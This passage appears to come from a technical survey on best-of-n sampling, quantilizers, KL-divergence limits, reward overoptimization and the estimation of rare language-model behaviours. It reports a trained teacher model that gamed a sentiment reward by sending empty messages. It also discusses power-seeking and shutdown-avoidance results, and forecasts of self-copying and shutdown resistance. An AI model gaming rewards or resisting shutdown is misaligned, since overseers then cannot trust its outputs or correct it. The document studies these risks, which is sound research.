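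The equivalence is correct about the amount of selection, since the quantilizer's divergence of log 64, or 4.16 nats, is exactly 6 bits. But the second half of the argument depends on a base distribution of random strategies, which contains every short program, including dangerous ones. Six bits of selection among 64 human-like answers is much less dangerous than six bits of selection among arbitrary programs.

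If the base distribution for a coffee-making robot is random motor commands, nearly all samples would leave it twitching on the floor, so useful behaviour would require an extremely small q. Suppose instead that the base distribution is people operating the robot by joystick, and that they succeed half the time. A quantilizer that imitates the best quarter of their attempts could succeed nearly always with 2 bits of selection, and it would do only things a person might have done.

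### Does random choice prevent power-seeking?

Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli raised a different objection in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They call a decision rule retargetable if changing its goal changes what it chooses. If staying switched on leaves more outcomes available than shutting down, a retargetable rule will favour staying on for most goals. Their result covers quantilizers as well as maximizers, so choosing at random from the top-ranked options isn't enough to remove this tendency.

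Suppose there are three possible outcomes, one reached by shutting down and two by staying on, and the base distribution gives each the same probability. A maximizer stays on under four of the six possible rankings of these outcomes. A quantilizer with q = 1/2 and best-of-2 are both more likely to stay on than to shut down under the same four rankings.

This argument assumes that relabelling the outcomes leaves the base distribution unchanged, which need not be true of a distribution learned from people. If the base distribution gives shutting down a probability of 98% and each of the other outcomes 1%, a quantilizer with q = 10% stays on at most 20% of the time, whatever its goal, and best-of-10 at most 18%. The protection again comes from the base distribution, so if the people the model imitates usually keep their options open, neither rule will make it more likely to shut down unless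 the proxy reward favours doing so.

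## How quickly does selection turn typical behaviour into extreme behaviour?

A single round of selection raises scores quickly but makes rare behaviours common only slowly. Half of best-of-64 winners come from the top 1.1% of the base distribution by score. But a behaviour that occurs in one base answer in 10,000 occurs in at most 0.64% of those winners, even if the scorer ranks it above everything else. Behaviour changes far faster when a system selects repeatedly, for example after every sentence of an answer or every step of a plan.

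### One round of selection

Let p be the base probability of some behaviour, such as recommending a dangerous home remedy. If answers with this behaviour always score highest, they are like the passing answers under pass/fail scoring, and the behaviour's probability after selection is

1 − (1−p)ⁿ

No scorer can exceed this ceiling, because best-of-n can only return a behaviour that appears in at least one of its draws. The table gives the ceiling for three base probabilities and the median score rank of the selected draw. That median is 0.5^(1/n), because the selected draw's rank falls below t with probability tⁿ.

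| n | Median score rank | Ceiling, p = 1 in 100 | Ceiling, p = 1 in 10,000 | Ceiling, p = 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.841 | 3.9% | 0.04% | 0.0004% |
| 16 | 0.958 | 14.9% | 0.16% | 0.0016% |
| 64 | 0.989 | 47.4% | 0.64% | 0.0064% |
| 1,000 | 0.9993 | over 99.9% | 9.5% | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | 0.99993 | over 99.9% | 63.2% | 1.0% |

Doubling n roughly halves the distance between the selected sample's median rank and 1. It also roughly doubles the ceiling on how often a behaviour can appear, as long as the behaviour remains rare. For a behaviour with base probability p, the ceiling reaches 50% at about 0.69/p samples and 99% at about 4.6/p. For a one-in-10,000 behaviour, that is about 6,900 and 46,000 samples. Each extra nat of divergence from the base distribution multiplies a small ceiling by about 2.7. At 10 nats, or about 60,000 samples, a one-in-a-million behaviour can appear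 up to 5.8% of the time.

If a behaviour appears in a single draw with probability p and is unrelated to the score, its probability under best-of-n stays at p for every n. If outputs with the behaviour always score lowest, best-of-n returns one only when all n draws have the behaviour, which happens with probability pⁿ.

Many behaviours fall between these cases. For example, a behaviour might occur only among the top-scoring 1% of answers, and in one in a hundred of those, regardless of their exact score. Its base probability is again one in 10,000. Best-of-64 returns it 0.47% of the time, not far below the ceiling, but the rate levels off at 1% as n grows.

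### Three senses of "extreme"

An answer can be extreme because it scores very high, because it shows behaviour that is rare in the base distribution, or because it causes serious harm. Of these, best-of-n reliably selects only for high scores. Whether the selected answers are also rare or harmful depends on which behaviours get high scores.

Almost every long answer is extremely improbable as an exact string of words, so "rare" has to describe a kind of behaviour. Very ordinary behaviour can also score highly. For example, when the reward is the model's own log-likelihood, as in one of the tests by Beirami and colleagues, unusual answers become less likely as n grows.

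A rare behaviour can also be what the operator wants. If a model solves a difficult mathematics problem one time in 10,000, choosing the best of 10,000 samples raises the success rate to 63%, provided the scorer always ranks a correct solution highest. A dangerous plan with the same base probability would be selected just as often if the scorer ranked it highest.

Selection can make harmful answers more or less common. Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice in one answer in 10,000. Best-of-64 returns such advice up to 0.64% of the time if the reward model scores it highly, and 0.01% of the time if the scores are unrelated to whether the advice is dangerous. If the reward model always scores the dangerous advice below the model's median answer, best-of-64 almost never returns it.

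### What the base distribution never produces

Best-of-n returns one of its draws from the base distribution, so a behaviour with a base probability of zero keeps a probability of zero for every n. Cohen and colleagues note that the same is true of any distribution with a finite KL divergence from the base. They consider this an advantage of limiting KL divergence over limiting total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. They prove that when a system maximizes reward under a total variation limit, only reward-maximizing actions become more likely, even if the base perfectly imitates a trusted person.

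This limit offers little reassurance in practice, because a language model's base distribution rules out very little. The model gives every token a probability above zero at every step. Unless the sampling settings discard the least likely tokens, almost any text is possible, including a detailed bad plan. Human writing contains scams and reckless schemes, so even a perfect imitator would sometimes produce them.

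An imperfect imitator also gives some probability to answers that people would never write, and training does little to prevent this. Suppose a model gives such answers a total probability of one in 10,000 and is otherwise perfect. Its average loss is higher than a perfect imitator's by −log(1 − 0.0001), or 0.0001 nats per answer, which would be very hard to notice during training. Yet if these answers score highest, best-of-10,000 returns one of them 63% of the time. Similarly, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that because training minimizes an average loss, models can still produce highly undesirable outputs on a small set of rare inputs.

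The reinforcement-learning experiment by Cohen and colleagues suggests that real models make this error. The trained system played a teacher in a written conversation, and the Mixtral base model played the student. The teacher earned a reward when a small sentiment model rated the student's replies as positive, and the researchers limited the teacher's divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, each of which earned half the maximum reward. With 10 nats, the teacher sent empty messages less consistently.

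If a policy always shows some behaviour and diverges from the base model by 10 nats, the base model must assign that behaviour a probability of at least e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing after remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." They conclude that the policy is probably further from the process that generated the training data than from the base model. The argument is rough, because the 10-nat teacher wasn't always silent and nobody counted such conversations in the data. If the base probability is one in 22,000, best-of-22,000 with a scorer that ranks silence highest would return a silent teacher about 63% of the time.

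Cohen and colleagues also describe a more cautious imitator that would avoid this problem. It keeps several models of the demonstrator that fit the data and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks a person for help. If the true demonstrator is among the models it considers, with high probability the imitator is no more likely than the demonstrator to take any given action. Best-of-n could then make an action at most n times as likely as it is for the demonstrator, and actions the demonstrator would never take would stay impossible. The researchers left open how to build a practical version.

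### Selecting at every step

The divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n, so a single round can apply little optimization. A system that writes a plan in ten steps could select at each step instead, drawing 16 continuations and continuing from the highest-scoring one. This takes about as much generation as drawing 16 complete plans.

The probability of a plan is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so its log density ratio is the sum of the steps' log ratios. Applying best-of-16 at each step adds at most log 16 − 15/16, or 1.835 nats, to the divergence. Ten steps can therefore add as much as 18.35 nats, compared with at most 1.835 for best-of-16 on complete plans. A single round of best-of-n needs an n of about 250 million to reach 18.35 nats.

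The caps on the density ratio multiply, as they do for repeated quantilization, so the cap for the whole plan is 16¹⁰, or about 10¹². That is over 4,000 times the cap of 250 million for the single round with the same divergence.

Applying best-of-n at each step allows a system to reach extreme results through a series of ordinary choices. Suppose a plan is dangerous only if it takes one particular option at each of ten steps, and the base distribution takes each of those options 10% of the time. The base distribution then produces the complete sequence with a probability of one in ten billion. If the scorer always ranks these options highest, best-of-16 takes the required option 81% of the time at each step and completes the whole sequence 13% of the time. Best-of-16 on complete plans would return the sequence less than twice in a billion attempts. To reach 13% with a single round of selection,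 the system would have to sample about 1.4 billion complete plans.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* analyses the most favourable case for selection in steps, in which a sequence's symbols are independent and its reward is the sum of theirs. To raise the average reward per symbol by a fixed amount, whole-sequence selection needs an n that grows exponentially with length, while symbol-by-symbol selection needs the same n at any length. With 100 symbols and normally distributed rewards, picking the better of two candidates for each symbol gains as much as picking the best of tens of millions of complete sequences.

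Words in real text depend on each other, so a practical system has to predict how good an unfinished answer is likely to be once complete. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a "prefix scorer" to estimate the average reward an unfinished answer would get if the base model wrote the rest. Their blockwise best-of-K method draws K continuations of a fixed number of tokens, keeps the one with the highest estimate, and repeats until the answer ends.

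The first experiment with blockwise selection used answer length as the reward, which can be measured exactly and so can't be overoptimized. With a small version of Google's PaLM 2 as the base model, choosing the best of six candidates for each block produced about the same length and divergence as choosing the best of 50 complete answers. By the formula, best-of-50 has a divergence of at most 2.93 nats and each choice among six blocks adds at most 0.96, so about three such choices are enough to match it.

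Blockwise selection worked less well when quality was harder to judge. For summaries and for helpful and harmless dialogue, it greatly improved on the base model but did not match best-of-K on complete answers at the same divergence. A likely reason is that the prefix scorer agreed with human preferences in about 63% of test comparisons, compared with 71% for the reward model for complete answers. Smaller blocks generally gave a worse win rate at a given divergence. However, the comparison with best-of-K is somewhat unfair to blockwise selection, because Mudgal and colleagues plotted blockwise selection at an upper bound on its divergence.

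Beirami and colleagues later proved that bound, which is the average number of blocks multiplied by (log n − (n−1)/n). They describe the effective n as growing exponentially with the number of blocks, because the method implicitly scores an exponentially large number of complete answers. The true divergence can be much lower than the bound when blocks are short, since short continuations often repeat. If the next few words are nearly certain, all 16 candidates may be identical, so choosing among them has no effect.

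*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) shows how quickly the bound can rise. It tests a method that works in blocks of 16 tokens and tries to improve whichever of several objectives is doing worst.

| Candidates per block | Upper bound on KL (nats) | Reward on the worst objective |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 9.4 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 18.1 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 27.7 | 1.27 |

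These bounds correspond to about 15 blocks per answer. A single round of best-of-n would need around three trillion samples to reach 27.7 nats. The gain in reward shrinks as the bound rises. The last doubling adds as much as 9.6 nats but raises the reward by only 0.14.

### How often rare outputs appear in practice

A model with many users produces rare outputs even without a scorer to select them. If each answer has probability p of showing a behaviour and every answer goes to a user, the chance that at least one of n answers shows it is 1 − (1−p)ⁿ. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives a million queries a day and has a one-in-a-million chance of answering each one harmfully. It produces one harmful answer a day on average, and at least one on 63% of days.

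For tasks with checkable answers, the same arithmetic shows how often repeated sampling finds a rare success. Researchers measure the share of problems for which at least one of n samples is correct, which is the success rate best-of-n would have with a perfect scorer. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that the negative logarithm of this share falls as a power of n for most, but not all, of the tasks and models tested. For example, if each tenfold increase in samples halves the negative logarithm, a share of 25% rises to 50% and then to 71%.

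*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines where this pattern comes from. On any single problem, the failure rate (1−p)ⁿ shrinks exponentially with n. The average over many problems shrinks more slowly, because the unsolved problems are increasingly those with a very small p. If p were spread evenly between 0 and 1 across problems, the average failure rate would be 1/(n+1). An operator therefore can't use a success rate averaged over a benchmark to work out how quickly a rare output will appear on one prompt.

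Measuring a small p directly takes many samples. If a behaviour has a probability of one in 10,000, the chance of seeing it in 500 answers is about 5%. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* describes direct sampling as infeasible for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, even though large-scale use can make such events "eventual certainties".

Angell and colleagues instead sample from an altered copy of the model that shows the behaviour more often. They record the original model's internal activations on examples with and without the behaviour, then add the average difference to the copy's activations as it writes. They weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of how often the original model shows the behaviour. This let them estimate probabilities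 of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. For flattery and invented facts in two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the method needed about 5% as many samples as direct sampling. Harmless rewordings of a query could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a measurement on one prompt is a poor guide to similar prompts.

Other methods also reach rare behaviour through repeated selection, like the ten-step plan, but keep track of the probability as they go. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use signals from inside the model to find unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event, and periodically shift their sampling budget to them. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than direct sampling on safety-related tasks, with both small and large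 models.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies repeated selection to prompts. Each round keeps the prompts that produce the most severe behaviour, generates variations that produce behaviour at least as severe, and raises the severity threshold. The estimated probability of the target behaviour is the product of the shares of prompts that pass each threshold. If a tenth pass in each of three rounds and 30% of the final prompts reach the target, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.3, or three in 10,000.

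Eshra and colleagues tested ten open models for runaway length and repetition, and two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for runaway length only. As few as 200 evaluations were enough to produce severe cases and estimate their probability. But the prompts were artificial strings of tokens, and the estimates varied considerably with how the prompts were generated. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the figures as a way to compare models under controlled conditions, and do not claim to show how often users encounter the behaviour.

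Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used a small sample of prompts to try to predict the worst case among many more. They measured the probability p that the model shows the behaviour on each prompt, then ranked the prompts by p. They found that, for the worst prompt, log(−log p) falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. For example, if the top 1% of prompts have a p of at least 0.1% and the top 0.1% have at least 1%, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by two thirds. The line then predicts a p of 4.6% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000.

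One test by Jones and colleagues covered power-seeking, resistance to being switched off and attempts by a model to copy itself elsewhere. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 system prompts, which are instructions that set up an assistant for a particular job and personality. The same model then answered questions with two options, one of which showed the unwanted behaviour. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability of the unwanted option among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Their average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts. When no prompt in the small sample had made the unwanted option more likely than not, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18 respectively.

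The researchers also predicted how many prompts would make the model prefer the unwanted option when no prompt in the small sample had done so. These forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 11, while those from the simpler method were off by a factor of more than 10,000. Developers can use such forecasts as a warning that a behaviour will probably appear, but not as a precise estimate of how often.

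These results come from selection among prompts, so they don't describe best-of-n on a single prompt. The same model wrote the prompts and questions and answered them. Jones and colleagues caution that its choices between two options may not match its behaviour in open-ended use. Each forecast uses only the ten highest probabilities in the sample. It also assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution, although users may bring new kinds of requests.

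*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) addresses that last problem by testing a new model on conversations that resemble real use. For types of misbehaviour whose rates changed by at least half after release, the simulation predicted the new rate better than a set of deliberately difficult prompts in all four comparisons, and better than the previous model's rate in eight of eleven. For types whose rates changed less, it beat the difficult prompts in only two of five comparisons and the previous model's rate in only three of nine. Eshra and colleagues note that the simulation can't resolve the rates of sufficiently rare events because it counts misbehaviour directly.

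## Can the right n be found in advance, and can a gentler selection rule help?

Finding the best n requires measuring true reward directly, such as with human ratings or checked answers, because the average proxy reward can't reveal a decline in quality. These measurements only cover n up to the number of answers collected per prompt, so quality could still fall at larger n. Several altered selection rules make a large n less risky, but they can lose some improvement when the proxy is accurate.

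### What a labelled sample can reveal

If an operator has a pool of answers to each prompt and knows their true rewards, Nakano and colleagues' estimator estimates the average true reward of best-of-n for every n up to the size of the pool. Labelling only the highest-scoring answers saves effort. In a pool of 1,000, the top 50 carry more than 99% of the weight in the estimate for best-of-100.

Each value of n depends mainly on a narrow band of the ranking. A new draw changes the result only if it beats the current winner. For any score rank u, the chance that the best of n draws lies below u and the next draw lies above it is

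uⁿ · (1 − u)

This is largest at u = n/(n+1). The effect of going from 64 samples to 65 therefore depends mostly on how true reward changes near rank 0.985. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) use this expression in *Whether or Where?* to prove that average true reward can't change direction more often as n grows than true reward does as rank increases. If true reward has a single peak along the ranking, the operator can stop at the first n where another sample doesn't raise average true reward.

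For the same reason, results from a small pool may not hold at larger n. Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and two scorers differ only in which answers they rank in the top 0.01%. The answers they select differ in average true reward by at most 0.01 at n = 100, but could differ by 0.63 at n = 10,000. Gui and colleagues prove that for any pool size and any measured curve, another ranking could give almost the same results up to that size, with its average reward later returning to the base average. They advise operators never to extrapolate a rising curve beyond the pool.

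Sampling error also makes small declines hard to detect. In one test, with 500 mathematics problems and 256 answers to each, accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points after its peak, with a 95% interval from a rise of 0.7 points to a fall of 2.3.

### A test for the top of the ranking

Gui and colleagues ask separately whether true reward will fall and where the fall begins. In their simulations, the proxy was a bounded true reward plus an independent error, and n went up to 512. With a very heavy-tailed error, true reward always peaked and then fell. When the correlation between proxy and true reward was 0.5, true reward peaked at n = 12 and then fell by 0.50 standard deviations. Raising the correlation to 0.95 moved the peak to n = 32 and reduced the fall to 0.30 standard deviations.

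With a much lighter power-law tail, the true reward was still rising at n = 512. The theory implies that it must eventually fall back to the base average, but halving the remaining gain takes roughly a billionfold increase in n, so an operator could reasonably ignore the decline.

For real reward models, they propose a statistic called tail excess, which is the average true reward of the highest-scoring answers minus the average for all answers to the same prompt. A negative value means the highest-scoring answers are worse than average. Like best-of-n, the statistic depends only on the order of the scores.

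The researchers tested it on PPE, a public benchmark for reward models that has 32 answers per prompt from four language models. Thirteen reward models and five tasks with checkable answers gave 65 combinations, and in each they compared the top four answers with all 32. Tail excess was negative in six combinations, all on MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems. The wrong programs near the top looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to contain a description of the function.

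The researchers then split the prompts in half. If tail excess was negative in one half, they chose the best n from that half and used it as a cap in the other. They repeated this with the halves swapped, which gave 130 trials in total. A cap clearly helped in nine of them. The table shows how well three measures identified those nine trials. The first column is the chance that a randomly chosen trial where a cap helped is scored as riskier than a randomly chosen trial where it didn't. Average precision would be about 0.07 for random guesses and 1 for a perfect ranking.

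| Measure | Correct ordering of two trials | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Tail excess | 98.3% | 0.825 |
| Accuracy on pairs of answers | 97.2% | 0.747 |
| Spread of the top scores, without labels | 35.5% | 0.057 |

The difference between the first two rows is within the margin of error. Ordinary pairwise accuracy did so well because the failures were severe. In four of the six flagged combinations, the reward model ranked a correct program above a wrong one less than half the time, so even best-of-2 was worse than a single sample. In the other two, the best n was 2. So for most of the flagged combinations, the useful advice was to stop using the reward model on that task. Tail excess should have an advantage when a reward model is accurate on ordinary pairs and fails only at the very top, but the benchmark contains no clear example of this.

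The cap raised accuracy over best-of-32 by 9.2 percentage points on the six flagged combinations and by an average of 0.85 points across all 65. The result for one reward model also depended heavily on which model wrote the answers. With Eurus-RM-7B on the programming problems, the top-scoring answers from a Llama model were 13 points more accurate than average, while those from Claude 3 Haiku were 13 points less accurate. An operator who changes the base model therefore has to repeat the test.

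A second experiment sampled up to 256 answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for each problem in MATH-500 and GSM8K. Accuracy showed a statistically supported fall at larger n in only one of 16 conditions, in which the researchers gave a reward model called Tulu the answers without the questions. Accuracy on MATH-500 then peaked at n = 4 and was 6 points lower at n = 256. The fall was no longer statistically supported when they kept the usual chat format and replaced the question with a placeholder, so the missing question can't fully explain it.

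### Choosing at random among the n

Soft best-of-n draws n answers as usual, but then picks one of them at random, favouring high rewards. The probability of picking answer i is

exp(rᵢ/β) / (sum of exp(rⱼ/β) over all n answers)

Given three answers with rewards of 1, 2 and 3, the rule picks the best one 67% of the time at β = 1, 98% at β = 0.25 and 42% at β = 4. As β approaches zero, the rule becomes ordinary best-of-n.

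For a fixed β, the output approaches the tilted distribution as n grows. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that

KL(tilted ‖ soft best-of-n) ≤ log(1 + V/n)

where V is the variance of exp(r/β) under the base distribution divided by the square of its mean. The divergence therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, and the paper shows that no faster rate is possible in general. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, V is at most sinh²(1/(2β)), whatever their distribution. This worst case can be very pessimistic. At β = 0.1, it requires about 550,000 samples to guarantee a divergence below 0.01 nats. If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, V is only 4, and 400 samples are enough.

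The guarantee concerns the proxy reward, so it doesn't ensure that the selected answers are good. It is useful because, with β fixed, a larger n can't push selection ever further towards the top of the ranking. In the earlier example where true reward rises and then falls with answer length, best-of-60,000 loses the whole gain, while soft best-of-n with β = 0.5 keeps a gain of about 1.00 at the same n. Plain best-of-32 does better than both, with a gain of 1.19, because it produces a narrower range of lengths. An operator who knows where true reward peaks may therefore not need the softer rule.

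Khalaf and colleagues propose a different form of randomness, Best-of-Poisson. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many samples. Averaging the best-of-n density over the random n gives

density at rank u = (μu + 1) · exp(μ(u − 1))

The density ratio is at most μ + 1, which is also the average number of samples, so best-of-n with that many draws has the same cap. For the same average score rank, Best-of-Poisson needs at most 0.007 nats more than the tilted distribution. That is close to optimal, but plain best-of-n needs at most about 0.02 nats more than the tilted distribution, so the possible improvement was small. Like best-of-n, Best-of-Poisson ignores the size of the rewards, and it doesn't prevent overoptimization. In Khalaf and colleagues' tests, its true reward rose and fell much as it did under best-of-n.

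### Tuning to the peak

To avoid that fall, Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, which takes a set of answers with both proxy and true rewards, converts the proxy rewards to ranks, and searches for the setting at which slightly stronger selection leaves the average true reward unchanged. For soft best-of-n applied to ranks, this happens when true reward and rank have zero covariance among the selected answers. A positive covariance means stronger selection would still help.

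The search assumes that the curve has at most one turning point, which isn't always true. The condition used to find the peak also holds at the bottom of a curve that falls and then rises. For best-of-n, it is simpler to estimate the average true reward at every n in the pool and choose the n with the highest estimate. This needs the same data and avoids both problems.

The researchers report that when they reversed the proxy within its top-scoring 5% of answers, a tuned soft best-of-n gained about 10% in true reward over plain best-of-n from around n = 50. In a more realistic test, a reward model called AlpacaRM supplied the true reward, and much smaller models trained on its preferences served as proxies, some with 25% noise in their training labels. The test used 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. When the true reward peaked, tuning found a setting near the peak. When the proxy was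 at odds with the true reward throughout, the best setting was to sample from the base distribution without selection.

### Bounds on the cost of a flawed proxy

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* analyses how soft best-of-n performs when the proxy is wrong. It replaces both proxy and true rewards with their ranks, so they lie between 0 and 1. Even if an answer has the highest possible reward and the other n − 1 draws have the lowest, its chance of selection is exp(1/β)/(exp(1/β) + n − 1). Multiplying by n gives a cap on the density ratio, and the logarithm of that cap is the paper's bound on the divergence from the base:

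KL ≤ log( n / (1 + (n−1)·exp(−1/β)) )

The bound never exceeds 1/β for any n, but it is loose. For n = 64 and β = 0.5, it gives 1.9 nats, while the tilted distribution that the rule approximates has a divergence of only 0.15 nats. In the limit of ordinary best-of-n, it gives log n, which is weaker than the usual formula.

The paper also bounds the regret, which is the shortfall in average true reward compared with always giving the best possible answer:

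regret ≤ √ε·(√C₁ + √C₂) + √(2·log(1 + (C₁−1)/n)) + β·log C₂

Here C₁ is one divided by the base probability of the answers that the proxy ranks highest, and C₂ is the same quantity for the answers with the highest true reward. Both measure coverage, and a large value means the base model rarely produces such answers. The weighted average of the squared error is ε, which gives large errors more weight as β shrinks. For ordinary best-of-n, the last term disappears, but ε becomes the largest squared error on any answer, however rare.

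Soft best-of-n therefore has the smaller bound when the errors are large but confined to a few answers. A smaller upper bound doesn't prove a smaller regret, and these bounds are often too large to be informative. For example, if the proxy is wrong by 0.5 on one answer in a thousand and exactly right on the others, and the best answers have a base probability of 1%, the bound is at least 10 for best-of-n and at least 1.1 for soft best-of-n with β = 0.1. Both exceed 1, the largest possible regret when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

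The experiment in the same paper used a one-billion-parameter model and prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, with another language model judging harmlessness. With a weak reward model, plain best-of-n got worse at large n, and softer selection reduced the decline. The differences were small, with all plotted scores between roughly 0.48 and 0.52.

### A pessimistic rule based on chi-squared divergence

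Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show that a small average error can't protect best-of-n at every n. If ε is now the reward model's root-mean-square error, they construct cases in which the regret is at least

0.95 · √(n·ε²/32)

or about 0.17·ε·√n. This grows at the same rate as the earlier ceiling on how much selection can amplify an error. Their argument uses an answer with a base probability of at least 3/n, which appears among n draws more than 95% of the time. Such an answer can have a large error without raising the average error much.

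Their alternative, as Yu and colleagues describe it, limits the chi-squared divergence from the base distribution and uses rejection sampling to produce the answer. The mathematics of such a penalty explains why it is cautious. To maximize average reward minus β/2 times the chi-squared divergence, the density ratio must be

max(0, r − t) / β

where t is the threshold that makes the probabilities add up to one. This ratio rises in a straight line with reward, while the tilted distribution's ratio rises exponentially. The operator draws answers and accepts each with a probability proportional to its ratio. Extra draws make it more likely that one is accepted, but the target distribution stays the same, so performance doesn't degrade as n grows.

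If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β = 0.02, the rule never returns an answer that scores below 0.8, and the highest-scoring answers become ten times as likely. The average reward is 0.933, and selection can amplify the root-mean-square error by a factor of at most 2.58. Best-of-14 has the same average reward and a factor of at most 2.69. In this example, the pessimistic rule is barely safer than best-of-n with a well-chosen n, and its main advantage is that drawing too many samples does no harm. Yu and colleagues describe a similar result in Huang and colleagues' experiments, where the rule's performance did not fall as n grew but rarely beat best-of-n at its best n. Yu and colleagues also call the rule "overly conservative", but they are promoting a rival method, so their judgment may be biased.

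### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues' own method, which they call caution, lowers the scores of individual answers that look unusual. They take the reward model's internal activations as it reads an answer and train a second, smaller network to predict them. The training data are ordinary answers from the base model, with no labels. The second network predicts well on familiar kinds of answer and badly on unfamiliar ones, so its error serves as a measure of novelty. The operator then selects the answer with the highest value of

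reward − λ · prediction error

This is still best-of-n with a different score, so the divergence formula and the density-ratio cap of n both apply. Only the ranking changes.

The researchers trained the predictor on GSM8K and also tested it on two harder benchmarks. The table gives accuracy at the best n, then at n = 512.

| Benchmark | Reward alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
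| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the combined score removes most of the fall in accuracy and reaches a higher peak. Yu and colleagues describe its accuracy as rising with n throughout, but their figures show a 1.5-point drop from the peak. Changing the strength of the penalty did not change the results much, though they were best when the penalty made up 60% to 80% of the combined score. A predictor trained to match a random network instead of the reward model did much worse. A larger predictor fitted the activations more closely but selected slightly worse answers, probably because it also predicted the activations for unusual answers well.

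On the other two benchmarks, the operator would have done better to ignore the reward. Part of the method's success may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000. The penalty moved it to 996th, which the researchers attribute partly to the answer lacking the required final line. The penalty also moved a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first. Accuracy on BigBench-Hard fell to 1.7%, which is worse than guessing because many of the questions are multiple choice, so badly formatted answers probably explain much of that collapse too.

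Yu and colleagues prove that caution beats best-of-n in a simplified setting where true reward is a linear function of the answer's features. The gap grows at least as fast as √(log n). The theorem requires strong assumptions about the predictor, and in practice, selecting from many samples could also pick answers that are wrong but look familiar.

### What each rule needs, and what restraint costs

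The rules differ mainly in what the operator has to know about the proxy's errors.

| Rule | What the operator needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on n from tail excess | True rewards of top-scoring answers | A fault rarer than the pool can show |
| Tuned soft best-of-n or Best-of-Poisson | Proxy and true rewards for similar prompts | New prompts with a different peak |
| Chi-squared penalty | The typical size of the error on base samples | A penalty that is too strong or too weak |
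| Caution | Unlabelled base answers and a penalty strength | Errors on familiar-looking answers |

A quantilizer, another gentler rule, needs a limit on the average harm, under the base distribution, that the proxy doesn't measure. Proxy scores alone are not enough to set the strength of any of these methods. Caution comes closest, but its best penalty strength still depends on how reliable the reward model is.

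When the proxy is accurate, soft best-of-n gains less than best-of-n from the same large number of samples. If rewards are normal with a standard deviation of 1, soft best-of-n with β = 1 approaches a gain of 1 standard deviation as n grows, while best-of-64 gains 2.34 and best-of-1,000 gains 3.24. The regret bounds show the same pattern. With a perfect proxy and a very large n, the bound goes to zero for best-of-n but stays at β·log C₂ for soft best-of-n. A penalty on unfamiliar answers has a different drawback, since it can reject a correct solution because the base model seldom writes one like it.

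Labels reduce this loss because they let the operator limit selection pressure only where needed. In the PPE experiment, Gui and colleagues left n at 32 wherever tail excess was not negative, so those tasks lost nothing. They also tuned a soft version of best-of-n on the same labels. It gained 9.2 points on the six flagged combinations, the same as capping n, so with labels available it made almost no difference which method they used.
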